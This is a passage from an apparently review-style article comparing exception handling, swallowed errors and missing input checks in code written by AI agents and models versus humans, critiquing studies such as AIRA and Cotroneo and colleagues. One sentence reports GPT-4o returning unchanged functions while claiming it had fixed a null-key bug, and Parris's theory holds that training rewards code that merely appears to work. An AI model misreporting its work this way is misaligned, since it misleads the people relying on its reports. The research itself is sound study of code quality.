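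*Beyond Bug Fixes* (Cynthia, Muttakin and Roy, 2026) used SonarQube to compare Python projects before and after 1,210 accepted bug fixes written by agents. The most frequent code smells were duplicated pieces of text (212 cases), overly complex functions (157) and unused parameters (114). No exception rule can have had more than 114 cases, which is just under 10% of the 1,190 issues found, whereas broad handling accounted for 14.9% of the Python issues in the larger study. The two results are compatible because SonarQube's rules differ from Pylint's, and a bug fix is often a small change to existing code that needs no new handler.

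The kind of task probably also matters in refactoring, which means reorganising code without changing what it does. Catching more exceptions changes a program's behaviour, so an agent that refactors properly has little reason to add a broad catch. Almukhtar, Ghammam and Ming (2026), in *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests*, ran Pylint on files before and after agents refactored them. About 24% of the 2,528 files had more issues afterwards, but the new issues were mostly breaches of convention, such as long lines.

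The GitHub studies miss most of the code that people copy from chat windows. *Developer-LLM Conversations* (Zhong, Zou and Adams, 2025) examined 587,568 conversations in which people had received code from ChatGPT models between April 2023 and July 2025. In the Python code from the models' first replies, the three most frequent Pylint warnings were for variables that reuse an outer name (9.9% of the pieces of code), unused imports (9.4%) and unused variables (3.7%). Pylint also classes bare catches and broad catches as warnings, so neither can have affected more than 3.7%.

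In the chats, unused imports were at least two and a half times as widespread as either exception fault, whereas the AI-authored commits had more than twice as many broad catches as unused imports. Part of the difference arises because Zhong and colleagues count a piece of code once however many times it breaks a rule, while Liu and colleagues count every case. The code also differs. Many chat replies are fragments, and 30.8% of the Python ones use a variable they never define, often perhaps because the rest of the program is in the user's own files. A fragment that sorts a list or draws a chart has few exceptions to catch, but an agent working on a complete program must handle files, networks and other people's code. The chats also involved models from GPT-3.5 to o1, whereas most of the commits date from after mid-2025, when many programmers had moved to newer models.

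## Swallowed exceptions in matched AI and human files

Liu and colleagues found broad catches in AI-authored commits but had no human code to compare them with. Parris (2026), in *AIRA*, compared files changed by coding agents with human-written files of similar size, looking for code that hides errors. The agents' files produced 263 failures on the check for suppressed exceptions, compared with 185 for an equal number of human files. The difference is probably too large to be chance, but it may be because the agents' files contained more exception handlers.

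### What AIRA checks

AIRA, short for AI-Induced Risk Audit, is a static analyser for Python, JavaScript and TypeScript. Parris built it around a property called *failure truthfulness*: a program's outputs should accurately show whether it succeeded or failed internally. A program can work perfectly as long as nothing goes wrong and still lack this property. Thirteen of AIRA's 15 checks run automatically, and the other two need a human reviewer. These four are the most relevant to exception handling:

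| Check | What it flags | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| C03, broad exception suppression | Code that swallows or neutralises exceptions | Varies |
| C01, success integrity | Code that reports success after a critical operation failed | High |
| C04, distributed fallback | Fallback values scattered through the code | Low |
| C06, ambiguous return contracts | `None` or null that could mean either "nothing there" or "failed" | Medium |

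High severity means clear concealment of a failure, medium means a risky ambiguity, and low means a fallback that may be acceptable in context. By these descriptions, the price function's bare catch has the problem that C06 targets. Its `None` would therefore rate as medium and a returned zero only as low, even though the zero is likely to do more damage to an invoice.

In Parris's first study, 11 of the 13 automatic checks each produced findings of only one severity. Parris takes this as a sign that each kind of fault has consistent consequences. But the scanner assigns severity by rule, and a rule that labels every finding "high" will do so whatever the real consequences are.

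The checks follow from Parris's theory that training rewards models for code that appears to work. Parris drew the theory from business systems that developers were building with AI tools. AIRA scanned 1,643 files from six of those systems and reported 4,120 problems, including 1,239 suppressed exceptions. That study had no human-written code for comparison, so it can't show whether the AI tools caused the problems.

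### A failed save that returns "ok"

Parris illustrates C01 with a function that saves data. Here is the same idea with names that fit the shop:

```python
def save_order(order):
    try:
        database.save(order)
        return {"status": "ok"}
    except Exception:
        logging.warning("Could not save order")
        return {"status": "ok"}
```

If the database is down, the shop loses the order and the caller still receives "ok". This is worse than a price of zero, which someone might notice on the invoice, because nobody is likely to look into the lost order until a customer asks about the missing tea.

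Parris wrote the example as an illustration and labelled it typical of AI. The "human-typical" version has no handler, so an exception from the save reaches the caller, and it also raises an exception if the save returns nothing. Parris did not base either label on a count and published no C01 results for either comparison with human code, so it is unknown how often agents write such functions or whether people write them less often.

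Pylint and Ruff would both flag this handler because it is broad. If it caught only database errors, both tools would pass it, and the function would still report lost orders as saved. It is therefore useful to also check what the handler returns.

Tests often miss this kind of code too. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (Moran, 2026) examined 4,882 pull requests from coding agents and found that error handling was the most consistently under-tested part. Tests missed up to 81.0% of it in Python and up to 86.0% in Java. A test would have to make the database fail on purpose to expose the false "ok".

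### The pilot and its outlier

The AI-written files came from the public dataset described in *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026), which contains 932,791 pull requests that five coding agents opened on GitHub up to 1 August 2025. For the pilot, Parris selected 300 files from pull requests that projects had accepted and compared them with 300 human files. Each group had 100 files in each of the three languages, and each file was between 100 and 2,000 lines long. The human files were supposed to come from projects whose latest commit was before January 2022, when few programmers used AI assistants.

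The agents' files averaged 0.267 high-severity findings per file and the human files 0.203, a ratio of 1.31. But the human files had more findings across all severities (279 versus 252).

The agents' higher rate of high-severity findings came entirely from JavaScript, where their files had 0.54 findings each and the human files had 0.17. In Python the rates were nearly equal (0.11 versus 0.12). In TypeScript the human files had more findings (0.32 per file versus 0.15), but 22 of their 32 findings came from a single file in the onlook-dev/onlook project. Without that file, the human rate falls to 0.10, slightly below the agents' rate.

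Parris tested how stable the TypeScript comparison was by repeatedly drawing six of the agents' projects at random, the same number as there were human projects. The agents' average equalled or exceeded the corrected human average in 51% of the draws, about what one would expect if there were no difference. The pilot therefore provides no good evidence of a difference in either direction for TypeScript.

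Leaving out the same file, one of 600, also raises the ratio for all three languages combined from 1.31 to 2.04. Parris reports no similar search for outliers among the agents' JavaScript files, which had 54 of the 80 high-severity findings on the AI side.

The outlier should not have been in the human group. According to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, Onlook's repository dates from June 2024, and its developers were still changing it in May 2025. Y Combinator's *Onlook*, the start-up investor's page about the company, describes a code editor for designers with a built-in AI chat. Its developers could well have used AI to write the file. Parris discusses the file only as a statistical outlier and does not mention its age. Its age and its outlier status each justify removing it, but a date rule that admitted a project from 2024 may have admitted others, and the paper does not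 name the remaining 20 human projects.

### The matched replication

Parris then rebuilt the human group, starting with 1,636 files from GitHub pull requests that showed no sign of AI use. A program selected files from this pool to match the agents' files in language and size, taking no more than four from any project. In the final comparison of 955 files from each group, the agents' files had 415 high-severity findings and the human files had 231, a ratio of 1.80.

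The table gives the number of high-severity findings per file in both studies:

| Language | Pilot: agents | Pilot: human | Ratio | Replication: agents | Replication: human | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JavaScript | 0.54 | 0.17 | 3.18 | 0.682 | 0.367 | 1.86 |
| Python | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.92 | 0.293 | 0.129 | 2.27 |
| TypeScript | 0.15 | 0.32 | 0.47 | 0.319 | 0.224 | 1.42 |
| All three | 0.267 | 0.203 | 1.31 | 0.435 | 0.242 | 1.80 |

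The agents' rate is now higher than the human rate in all three languages, which is the paper's best evidence for a general difference. However, Python went from parity to the largest ratio of the three, and the new human group explains little of that change. The human rate in Python barely moved, while the agents' rate rose from 0.11 to 0.29, even though both samples of agents' files came from AIDev. The result seems to depend heavily on which of the agents' files are in the sample.

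Clustering may be part of the reason. The agents' files came from 135 projects, an average of 7.1 per project, so the limit of four files per project cannot have applied to them. The human files averaged 3.4 per project. A few projects with unusual coding practices could therefore have pushed up the agents' rate, much as Onlook pushed up the human rate in the pilot.

The size of the gap also depends on AIRA's severity labels. The ratio is 1.80 for high-severity findings, 1.16 for medium and 0.98 for low. If all findings count equally, the totals are 1,196 and 914, and the ratio drops to 1.31.

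### The result for exceptions alone

Parris also published failure counts for six of the 13 automatic checks in the replication:

| Check | Agents' files | Human files | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exception handling (C03) | 263 | 185 | 1.42 |
| Safety relaxed in some environments (C09) | 23 | 13 | 1.77 |
| Background tasks (C08) | 80 | 96 | 0.83 |
| Output presented with too much confidence (C13) | 43 | 45 | 0.96 |
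| Fallback values (C04) | 33 | 35 | 0.94 |
| Ambiguous return values (C06) | 30 | 32 | 0.94 |

The ratio for exceptions alone is 1.42, well below the headline figure of 1.80. The pilot's counts for the same check, 61 and 43, happen to give the same ratio.

The two ratios appear to use different units. The scan of the six business systems found as many low-severity findings as fallback findings, so fallbacks evidently accounted for all of them. The agents' files in the replication had 65 low-severity findings but only 33 fallback failures. The table therefore seems to count files that failed a check at least once. On that reading, 27.5% of the agents' files and 19.4% of the human files suppressed at least one exception.

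The headline ratio could be larger because the agents' faulty files each contained more suppressed exceptions, or because other checks contributed. Parris's figures are not enough to tell which. By the first study's severities, only two of the six checks in the table, C03 and C09, produce high-severity findings. The unpublished checks include C01, but also some that have little to do with exceptions, such as one for write operations that a program may repeat by accident. Because the headline ratio may include findings from those checks, the 1.42 is the better measure of swallowed exceptions.

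The AI and human files were nearly equal on fallback values and ambiguous returns, which doesn't fit Parris's theory well. If agents had a general tendency to hide failures, they should also return more defaults and more unexplained `None`s. Parris accepts that the data support only a narrower claim, centred on exception handling. The human files had a higher count for background tasks, which suggests that the scanner doesn't simply flag more of everything in an agent's file.

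Parris gives no confidence intervals for the replication. If every file is independent, the counts give a 95% interval of roughly 1.2 to 1.7 for the exception ratio. Files from the same project tend to be similar, though, and a correlation of 0.2 between them would widen the interval to about 1.1 to 1.8. The 0.2 is a guess, but the correlation would have to be considerably higher for chance to plausibly explain a ratio above 1.

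### Other explanations for the gap

AIRA's results are per file, and the paper does not report how many handlers the files contained. Suppose every handler has a 10% chance of swallowing an exception, whoever wrote it. A file with two handlers then has a 19% chance of containing at least one such handler, and a file with three has a 27% chance. Those are almost exactly the rates in the replication. One extra handler per file could therefore produce the whole gap, even if the agents were no worse than humans at writing handlers.

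The agents' files might well have had more handlers because of what the software does. Parris matched the files on language and size but not on domain, and a file that queries a database needs more handlers than one that does arithmetic. Choosing both groups from the same projects would remove much of this problem. Parris built a separate human pool because the file changes stored in AIDev included no usable human ones. Kraishan started from the same dataset and solved this by downloading the changed files from GitHub.

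Humans may also have written some of the handlers in the agents' files. The paper describes no step that separates the lines an agent wrote from those already in the file. In Kraishan's data, the median pull request changed fewer than 100 lines for every agent except Claude Code, so most handlers in a 600-line file could be older than the agent's contribution. If that older code resembles the human group's, it hides part of the true difference. But if agents tend to work in projects that already swallow many exceptions, the older code could create a difference that the agents did not cause. Kraishan avoided the problem by searching only the added lines.

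The human group may also contain AI-written code. Parris states no date limit for the human files in the replication, and the filters could remove only files whose AI use someone had recorded. But as with Kraishan's human group, hidden AI code would probably make the measured gap smaller, so it is unlikely to explain the gap.

A more basic concern is that one person developed the theory, derived the checks from it, built the scanner and ran the comparison. Checks based on faults Parris had noticed in AI-assisted code could easily leave out faults that people make more often. AIRA can therefore show only which group has more of the faults on its list, not which handles failures worse overall.

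Parris also cautions that some flagged patterns are intentional but, unlike Liu and colleagues, does not estimate how many findings were real. The closest thing to an accuracy check is a comparison with a language model, MiniMax-M2, which Parris asked to apply the same audit to three files from the business systems. The scanner reported 15 failed checks across two of the files, and the model marked all 15 as passes. In the third file, the model also reported five of the scanner's seven failures.

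Parris concludes that models overlook hidden failures when they review code as well as when they write it. That would fit the concern that model judges mistake excessive handlers for careful work. But the scanner may just as easily have flagged sound code, and we can't tell whether it or the model reviewers were right without a human reading the three files.

Finally, the results describe agents that are now old. Kraishan's agent pull requests come from the part of AIDev with detailed records and date from December 2024 to July 2025. OpenAI Codex wrote about three quarters of the accepted ones (18,004 of 24,014). Parris doesn't break the results down by agent, so the AI side of the comparison may mostly show how Codex handled exceptions in mid-2025.

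### Independent evidence

No one else appears to have rerun AIRA. The nearest independent comparison is by Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*. They searched GitHub for comments in which programmers credited an AI tool with writing code, and treated only the function or file each comment referred to as AI-generated. They read 100 of the functions and 100 of the files, and confirmed 87 of the functions and 98 of the files.

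Their human control is stricter than Parris's. For each piece of AI-generated code, they looked for human code in the same project and language, preferably from the same directory and within 20% of its length. The human code also had to predate the project's first known use of AI. They found matches for 36,855 functions and similar units and for 7,471 files.

Mao and colleagues then ran CodeQL, GitHub's security-oriented static analyser, on both groups. Two categories from MITRE's catalogue made up a larger share of the alerts in the AI-generated code. CWE-390 covers errors that a program detects but does nothing about, which fits Parris's result. CWE-248 covers uncaught exceptions, which make a program fail openly, nearly the opposite of what Parris's theory predicts.

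However, the AI-generated code had fewer alerts overall, with 10.04 per 1,000 lines compared with 13.56 in the human code. Ignored errors would therefore be more common per line in the AI code only if their share of alerts was at least 1.35 times their share in the human code. *What is the Difference Between Me and You* (2026) also found more total defects in human-written Python than in Python from ChatGPT or DeepSeek, but fewer than in Python from Qwen.

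Mao and colleagues' study and AIRA cover different ways of using AI, so the lower total in the first doesn't contradict AIRA's result. The programmers in Mao and colleagues' study, who credited a tool in a comment, had mostly used general-purpose models such as ChatGPT and may have corrected the code before adding it to their projects. For AIRA, Parris looked at accepted pull requests from AIDev, which agents had written and submitted in full.

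## Large comparisons in which human code shows more exception defects

Parris found more suppressed exceptions in agents' files than in human ones, but *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori, 2025) described improper exception handling as characteristic of human code. The paper compared over 500,000 human-written functions with AI versions of the same functions. Its Java figures support the description, since the human code has more broad catches. In Python, however, the most common exception warning in the human code flags handlers that do report the failure to the caller.

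### Pairing human functions with AI versions

The human code consists of 285,249 Python functions from 12,632 GitHub projects and 221,795 Java functions from 4,296 projects. The functions come from CodeSearchNet, a dataset released in 2019, so they predate AI coding assistants. Each function has a docstring, a short description of what it does. ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo, as of April 2023), DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen2.5-Coder each wrote their own versions from these descriptions.

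This design controls for the task much better than Parris's method of matching files by size. But the descriptions averaged only about 25 tokens (words or parts of words), and the models were given nothing from the surrounding project. A model asked to write a function that loads a customer's settings, for example, would have no information about which exceptions the project's other functions raise or which ones the new function's callers expect. The researchers also did not test whether the AI versions worked.

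Cotroneo and colleagues ran the static analysers Pylint on the Python functions and PMD on the Java ones. They left out rules about style and documentation, then sorted by hand the remaining 350 Pylint rules and 226 PMD rules into six classes of defect. The "checking" class, which covers faulty validation and error handling, contains 23 of the Pylint rules and 26 of the PMD rules.

These classes mix exception handling with other problems. "Checking" includes PMD's rule against empty `catch` blocks and a Pylint rule about network requests without a time limit. The most common exception warning in the human Python code is in a different class, "algorithm", with 117 other Pylint rules. The counts for individual rules are therefore more useful than the class totals.

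### What the exception rules found

The Python warning is `raise-missing-from`, which appeared 10,108 times in the human functions, or about 3.5 times per 100 functions. It applies when a handler catches one exception and raises another without linking the two:

```python
except FileNotFoundError:
    raise PriceError("This product has no price file")
```

To pass Pylint's check, the programmer has to name the caught exception `err` and add `from err` to the end of the second line, which marks the missing file as the cause. Python 3 normally shows both exceptions in the error message, so omitting the link loses little information. Many of the human programmers may also have been unable to add the link, because Python 2 rejects `from err` and many projects still supported Python 2 in 2019.

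This handler is narrow, and the caller learns that something went wrong. Replacing the `raise` with `return 0` would remove the warning, but the handler would then swallow the exception. The 10,108 warnings therefore show that human programmers wrote many handlers that pass failures on, which is hardly evidence of bad exception handling.

The Java evidence is stronger. PMD flagged 9,749 handlers for general exception types in the human functions, or 4.4 per 100 functions. *What is the Difference Between Me and You*, which the same three researchers published in 2026, lists the five most frequent rules for each author, human or model. A rule missing from an author's list can't be more common than the fifth rule on it, which gives an upper limit for the unpublished counts:

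| Warning | Human | ChatGPT | DeepSeek | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python: new exception not linked to the original | 10,108 | up to about 7,000 | up to about 13,000 | up to about 31,000 |
| Java: handler for a general exception type | 9,749 | up to about 7,000 | up to about 9,000 | up to about 6,000 |
| Java: handler prints the exception's trace | up to 9,749 | up to about 7,000 | about 14,000 | up to about 6,000 |

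All three models therefore wrote fewer generic handlers in Java than the human programmers did. In Python, code from DeepSeek and Qwen may have triggered `raise-missing-from` more often than the human code did. The rule was among the five most frequently triggered in the human code, with 10,108 cases, but that count would have been too low to reach the top five for either model.

In the row on printed traces, DeepSeek's functions did worse than the human ones, with at least 1.4 times as many calls to Java's `printStackTrace()`. This method prints the chain of calls that led to an exception, so programmers almost always call it inside a handler. A handler that does nothing else has swallowed the exception. Cotroneo and colleagues treat these calls as leftover debugging code, but the calls are at least as relevant to exception handling as unlinked exceptions are.

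The 2026 paper adds 280,518 functions in C, where DeepSeek's code also ignored failures. C has no exceptions, and its functions usually report a failure through their return value. DeepSeek's code failed to check such a value 17,010 times, while the human C code had at most 7,583 defects in the whole "checking" class.

Cotroneo and colleagues also ran a security analysis with Semgrep, which searches code for risky patterns, and grouped the findings by MITRE's categories. The human Python code had 13,157 findings under CWE-754 (improper checks for unusual or exceptional conditions), compared with 8,214 for Qwen, 1,539 for ChatGPT and 528 for DeepSeek. The researchers take this as confirmation that human programmers often leave out exception handling.

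That reading is doubtful because Semgrep matches patterns in existing code, and a missing handler leaves little to match. The findings could instead come from something like `assert`, a statement that checks a condition but that Python skips in optimised mode. If so, the human code would have more findings because it contains more checks. Nearly all of the CWE-754 findings also had Semgrep's lowest severity.

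### One rule behind almost half of the human total

The human Python functions had far more defects of all kinds than ChatGPT's (429,247 versus 185,110), but a single rule, `protected-access`, accounts for 202,259 of the human defects, or 47%. It flags code outside an object's class that uses the object's internal parts, which Python programmers mark with an underscore. Both papers point out that experienced programmers often do this on purpose.

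Many of these warnings may not be real violations, because the researchers analysed each function outside its original file. A method is allowed to read `self._cache`, an internal part of its own object, but Pylint cannot detect that the access is allowed when the method is removed from its class. Short functions written from a description are less likely to depend on an object's internal parts. ChatGPT's versions triggered the rule only 7,108 times, although Qwen's triggered it 105,770 times.

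Without this contested rule, the human total falls to about 227,000 defects and ChatGPT's to about 178,000. The human functions were also almost twice as long, averaging 12.8 lines compared with 6.8. Excluding the rule and adjusting for length reverses the result, with roughly 62 defects per 1,000 lines of human code and 92 per 1,000 lines of ChatGPT's.

The same problem affects the generic handlers in Java. The human functions had about 3.1 of them per 1,000 lines. If ChatGPT's code had the maximum of about 7,000 generic handlers, its rate would be about 3.5 per 1,000 lines, slightly above the human rate. ChatGPT's true number could be much lower, so the published figures show only that the human code had more generic handlers per function.

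The 2026 paper reports a correlation of 0.55 between the length of the human Java functions and the total number of defects in them. More complex functions also had more defects, but most of that relationship disappeared once the researchers controlled for length.

### Exercises with little to catch

*Is LLM-Generated Code More Maintainable & Reliable than Human-Written Code?* (Santa Molison, Moraes and colleagues, 2025) also found fewer bugs in AI code. The study used SonarQube to compare solutions from OpenAI's GPT-4o with human ones from APPS, a collection of 10,000 Python exercises ranging from beginner tasks to competition problems. The published percentages imply that SonarQube flagged 427 bugs in the human solutions and 20 in those GPT-4o wrote without examples or extra training.

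This result provides almost no evidence about exceptions. SonarQube's standard Python rules include some on exception handling, but Santa Molison and colleagues don't name those rules or report counts for them. Programmers also have little reason to write a handler in these exercises, because a typical solution reads numbers in a guaranteed format, calculates an answer and prints it. The researchers note that the people who wrote the human solutions were trying to get the right answer and may not have cared about quality.

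Code with few flagged bugs can still fail. When the researchers ran 15 solutions from each group, all the human solutions passed their tests, but only eight of GPT-4o's did. One of the AI solutions they examined crashed with a `ValueError` because it tried to convert unsuitable text to a number.

Another comparison on small tasks had the opposite result but is no more informative about exceptions. *Investigating The Smells of LLM-generated Code* (Paul, Zhu and Bayley, 2025) tested four models on 1,000 Java tasks from textbooks and the programming forum Stack Overflow. The models' code had 63% more smells on average than the reference solutions, but indentation errors made up nearly four fifths of the excess. Empty `catch` blocks were too rare to compare; the models averaged 1.5 each, and the reference solutions had one.

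In tasks about exception handling, the models' code had about 40% more smells than the reference code. But Paul and colleagues counted smells of every kind, so the extra ones may not have been in the exception handlers. They also found slightly more unclosed files and other resources in the models' code (573 versus 539), a form of missing clean-up, but a difference that small could easily depend on the choice of tasks.

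### Equal habits, different counts

A group of functions can have more bad handlers simply because it has more operations that can fail. Suppose that 40% of human functions and 10% of AI-written ones use files, networks or something else outside the program, and that each of these functions has one handler. The table shows what happens in 1,000 functions of each kind if both authors make 30% of their handlers too broad, and what happens if the model makes 60% of them too broad:

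| | Human | Model with equal habits | Model with worse habits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handlers | 400 | 100 | 100 |
| Share that are too broad | 30% | 30% | 60% |
| Broad handlers | 120 | 30 | 60 |

If people and the model are equally likely to make a handler too broad, the human code has four times as many broad handlers. Even if the model is twice as likely to do so, the human code still has twice as many.

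This could explain the Java result. Functions in mature projects often read files and call other services, while a model working from a 25-token description may write a self-contained function. But no one has published what share of the human and model functions use files or networks, and some of the Python figures suggest that the models' functions could fail in just as many ways.

For example, Pylint flags code that opens a text file without specifying its encoding. It flagged this 14,312 times in ChatGPT's functions and at most 10,108 times in the human functions. Semgrep found 13,419 places where ChatGPT's code might let an attacker run operating system commands, compared with 2,243 in the human code. The human programmers may have specified the encoding more often and run commands more safely. They may also have called functions elsewhere in the project that opened the file or ran the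 command, whereas the models had to do it directly.

If the models' functions faced as many possible failures as the human-written ones, the low number of generic handlers suggests that the models often wrote no handler at all. The 2026 paper similarly attributes the models' functions being about half as long to their tendency to leave out error handling, edge cases and input checks. The researchers inferred this from the length and complexity of the code and did not count handlers.

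DeepSeek returned nothing for 19,612 of the Python functions and 19,071 of the Java ones. Qwen's Python code had about 31,000 unnecessary `pass` statements, many probably in placeholder functions containing only a description and `pass`. Empty functions lower any per-function rate of bad handlers, because they are counted but can't contain a handler.

### Older models and newer ones

The models also differ between the studies. Cotroneo and colleagues' ChatGPT results come from a 2023 model that wrote one short function at a time. Parris's files come from coding agents that worked on whole projects, probably mostly in the first half of 2025. These agents can read the surrounding code and have to make their changes work with it, so they have more reason to write exception handlers and more opportunities to write bad ones.

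The 2026 paper includes a small test of gpt-oss-20B, a newer OpenAI model, on 1,000 of the Python tasks and 1,000 of the Java tasks. The model wrote longer functions than ChatGPT in both languages. Its Python functions also triggered more Pylint warnings, while its Java functions had about as many defects as ChatGPT's.

The difference in length almost disappeared with Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic released in May 2026. The researchers gave it 600 tasks in Python, Java and C. On average, its Python functions were 98.7% as long as the human ones, and its Java functions were 94.9% as long. The analysers found 933 defects in its code and 947 in the human code. In Java, Claude's code had more defects than the human code (313 versus 268).

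These tasks were not typical, because the researchers chose them from cases in which at least two of the older models had triggered several warnings of the same kind. The original human functions were public, so Claude may have seen them during training, which would make its versions more similar to them. The results still suggest that the short, sparse functions in the 2025 comparison were a feature of those models and not of AI-written code in general. The paper does not give separate figures for Claude's exception handling.

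### What each comparison can answer

Cotroneo and colleagues have the best evidence on how many broad catches to expect when an older model writes a single function from a short description. In Java, the models' functions contain fewer than the human versions. The 2026 paper uses the same Python and Java data, so its agreement on this point is not independent confirmation.

Parris's comparison is more relevant to a maintainer who accepts an agent's changes to an existing project. It matches files by size, so longer human code can't explain the result. Mao and colleagues' comparison is more relevant when programmers add code from general-purpose models such as ChatGPT to a project themselves.

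These comparisons don't show whether a handler written by a model is more likely to be bad than one written by a person, because none of the researchers reported the total number of handlers on each side. Those totals may be easiest to get for the function pairs, since Cotroneo and colleagues have released all the code. Counting the file and network operations that have no handler would also show whether the models avoided broad catches by handling failures well or by not handling them.

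## Missing checks and missing error paths

Language models often leave out checks that human programmers include, a fault that counting bad exception handlers does not detect. Li, He and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing the Robustness of LLM-Generated Code*, compared Java functions from four small models with human versions and found that 35.2% of the models' functions were less robust, nearly always because a condition was missing.

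### Why analysers rarely see a missing check

An analyser can report a missing check only if it has a specification of what the program should check. Even with a rule against negative prices, it couldn't determine whether the check belongs in the price function or in the program that writes the file.

Null values are a partial exception. In C, a pointer holds the address of some data, or null if there is none, and a program that follows a null pointer usually crashes. An analyser can trace the possible paths through a function and report any where the pointer could be null. In *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?*, Chong, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o, Ministral 3 and Qwen3-Coder 212 small tasks from eight C projects and ran the Clang analyser on the results. It found 9 to 18 null-pointer faults in each model's code.

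In one task from Collections-C, a library of data structures, three functions used a stored key without checking whether it was null. The human programmer added the check. The prompt described the bug as occurring when the table already held a null key, but GPT-4o returned all three functions unchanged and wrote that it had fixed the problem.

For most other checks, researchers need an outside standard of what the code should have done. They have used human solutions to the same task, written rules for library functions, and errors that occur when the code runs.

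### Counting conditions against human code

Li and colleagues used CoderEval, a benchmark with 230 Java tasks from real open-source projects. Each task comes with a description, the function's signature, tests and the original human-written code. The researchers gave the tasks and some surrounding code to two sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder and two of DeepSeek-Coder. These models have between 1.3 and 7 billion parameters, which was small even in 2025.

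In an earlier version of the paper, they scored robustness with a numerical index. They extracted every simple condition from the `if` statements and loops, such as `packets > 0`, and compared the model's conditions with the human ones:

index = (conditions in both versions + conditions only in the model's version) / (conditions in the human version) − 1

A negative score is meant to show that the model's function is less robust than the human one. But the index only compares how many conditions each version has, because the two terms in the first bracket add up to all the model's conditions. Suppose a human function checks for a missing path and for a packet count of zero. A model's version that checks only the path scores −0.5, which seems fair. A version that checks neither but contains two irrelevant conditions, such as `debug` and `verbose`, scores 0, the same as the human function.

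By this index, 43.1% of the models' functions were less robust than the human ones, 42.9% were equal and 14.1% were more robust. The latest version of the paper, from September 2025, uses a language model instead of the index to evaluate the functions, and the share of less robust functions falls to 35.2%. A language model can ignore an irrelevant condition and recognise a check written in an unusual way. However, model judges tend to favour elaborate code, and the human functions usually had more conditions, so even the lower figure may exaggerate the gap.

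Li and colleagues attribute over 90% of the deficiencies to missing conditional checks. For the earlier version, they read 400 of the weaker functions and found that null checks were missing most often. Most of the other missing checks were for a specific value (such as an array length of zero), a range, or a true-or-false flag.

In that version, the sampling method partly guaranteed the result. The researchers used the index to choose which functions to read, and this selected functions with fewer conditions than the original. A function that lacked only a `try` block would not have entered the sample.

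The study also provides very little evidence about missing handlers, because only about 3% of the functions had a `try` block, whether a model or a person wrote them. The larger Qwen model used a `try` block in 80% of the cases where the human programmer did, and the smaller one did so in 25%. Those percentages seem to mean only four functions out of five and one out of four, so the difference between the models rests on very few cases.

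About 70% of the missing checks belonged on the first line of the function, where programmers usually validate inputs. This share may be somewhat too high, because for the earlier version the researchers recorded only the first problem in each function.

Li and colleagues also examined which tokens the models ranked highly but didn't choose. The models generate code one token at a time, and in this study they always took the top-ranked token. In the earlier version, `if` was among the top three candidates in 69% of the cases where a check was missing. Li and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the models implicitly recognise the need for a check. It may be, but `if` is a common way to start a line of Java and might rank just as high where no check is needed.

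Their tool, RobGen, raises the ranking of `if` at such points. In the earlier version of the paper, this increased the smaller Qwen model's average from 1.97 to 5.40 conditions per function, compared with 2.03 in the human code. But the share of tasks the model solved fell from 39.1% to 37.0%, so adding conditions evidently doesn't improve a function if they are the wrong ones.

### Rules for using library functions

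Zhong and Wang (2023), in *Can LLM Replace Stack Overflow?*, had earlier checked models' code against fixed rules. Their benchmark, RobustAPI, has 41 rules for 18 methods from Java APIs, which are the sets of functions that libraries offer to other programs. Some rules require a check before a call, some require calls in a certain order (such as closing a file after writing to it), and others require a `try` block around the call.

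The checker builds a syntax tree from the model's code and lists the method calls and control structures in order. It then looks up the rule for each method and finds the longest sequence that the code and the rule have in common. If the code doesn't match the rule, the checker reports a misuse. Unlike Pylint's exception rules, it can report a missing `try` block.

Zhong and Wang gave four models 1,208 questions from Stack Overflow, and 62% of GPT-4's code contained a misuse. They had kept only questions whose human answer contained a misuse, so the human rate on these questions was 100%. GPT-4's rate is therefore not comparable to the 31% that an earlier study found for code in Stack Overflow answers. Llama 2 had the lowest rate of the four models, partly because most of its answers contained no code.

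Some of the rules require redundant checks. One requires a call to `File.exists()` before `File.createNewFile()`, but `createNewFile()` already checks for an existing file and returns false if it finds one.

The paper's own example of correct code has a different problem. It opens, reads and closes a file inside one `try` block, with a handler for `Exception`. If the read fails, Java skips the line that closes the file, so the clean-up the rule is meant to ensure doesn't happen. The handler is also a broad catch, so a model that learned from this example could do better on RobustAPI while triggering SonarQube's rule against generic handlers.

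Later research defines "API misuse" more broadly. *Identifying and Mitigating API Misuse in Large Language Models* (2025) also counts unnecessary calls and calls to the wrong method, so a misuse rate under that definition is a less precise measure of missing checks.

### Errors that occur when the code runs

*Unreliable in Practice?* (Nogueira, Vieira and Campos, 2026) examines the largest collection of failures, 86,726 failing programs in C, C++, Java and Rust. Seven models wrote the programs as solutions to 1,651 contest-style programming problems. The models were GPT-4.1-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, gpt-oss-120b and four smaller open models.

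About 61% of the programs (52,669) failed to compile, typically because of a missing import or a mismatch between types. Only the remaining 34,057, which failed while running, could have failed for lack of a check. The table shows the most relevant causes as shares of the runtime errors in each language, for solutions that the models wrote in response to an ordinary prompt:

| Cause | C | C++ | Java | Rust |
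|---|---|---|---|---|
| Index outside the valid range | 51.1% | 60.0% | 45.5% | 28.1% |
| Incorrect input processing | 1.2% | 4.3% | 25.8% | 22.2% |
| Number too large for its type | 4.9% | 3.8% | 5.4% | 44.0% |
| Use of a null pointer | 2.2% | 2.6% | 3.5% | 0.0% |
| Division by zero | 3.1% | 4.6% | 2.3% | 0.7% |

Nogueira and colleagues conclude that generated code often omits basic input validation, but give no single figure for it. The nearest category is incorrect input processing, which accounts for 2,414 of the 14,322 runtime errors in the table's data, or 17%. That is about 1% of the roughly 231,000 solutions the models wrote to that prompt.

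That category covers errors that result from wrong assumptions about the format of the input, such as a program that crashes on a blank line it didn't expect. Even these errors are not really omitted validation, because the blank line is valid in a contest problem, and a program that checked for it and reported an error would fail the test too. The tests also contain no invalid input, so a program with no validation can pass them. The study therefore can't show how often models fail to validate what a user types.

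An index error is sometimes closer to a missing check. In one of the Java examples, a loop reads the value two places before position `i` without first checking that `i` is at least 2. When `i` is 1, the program tries to read position −1 and Java throws an exception. A guard or a later starting point for the loop would have prevented this.

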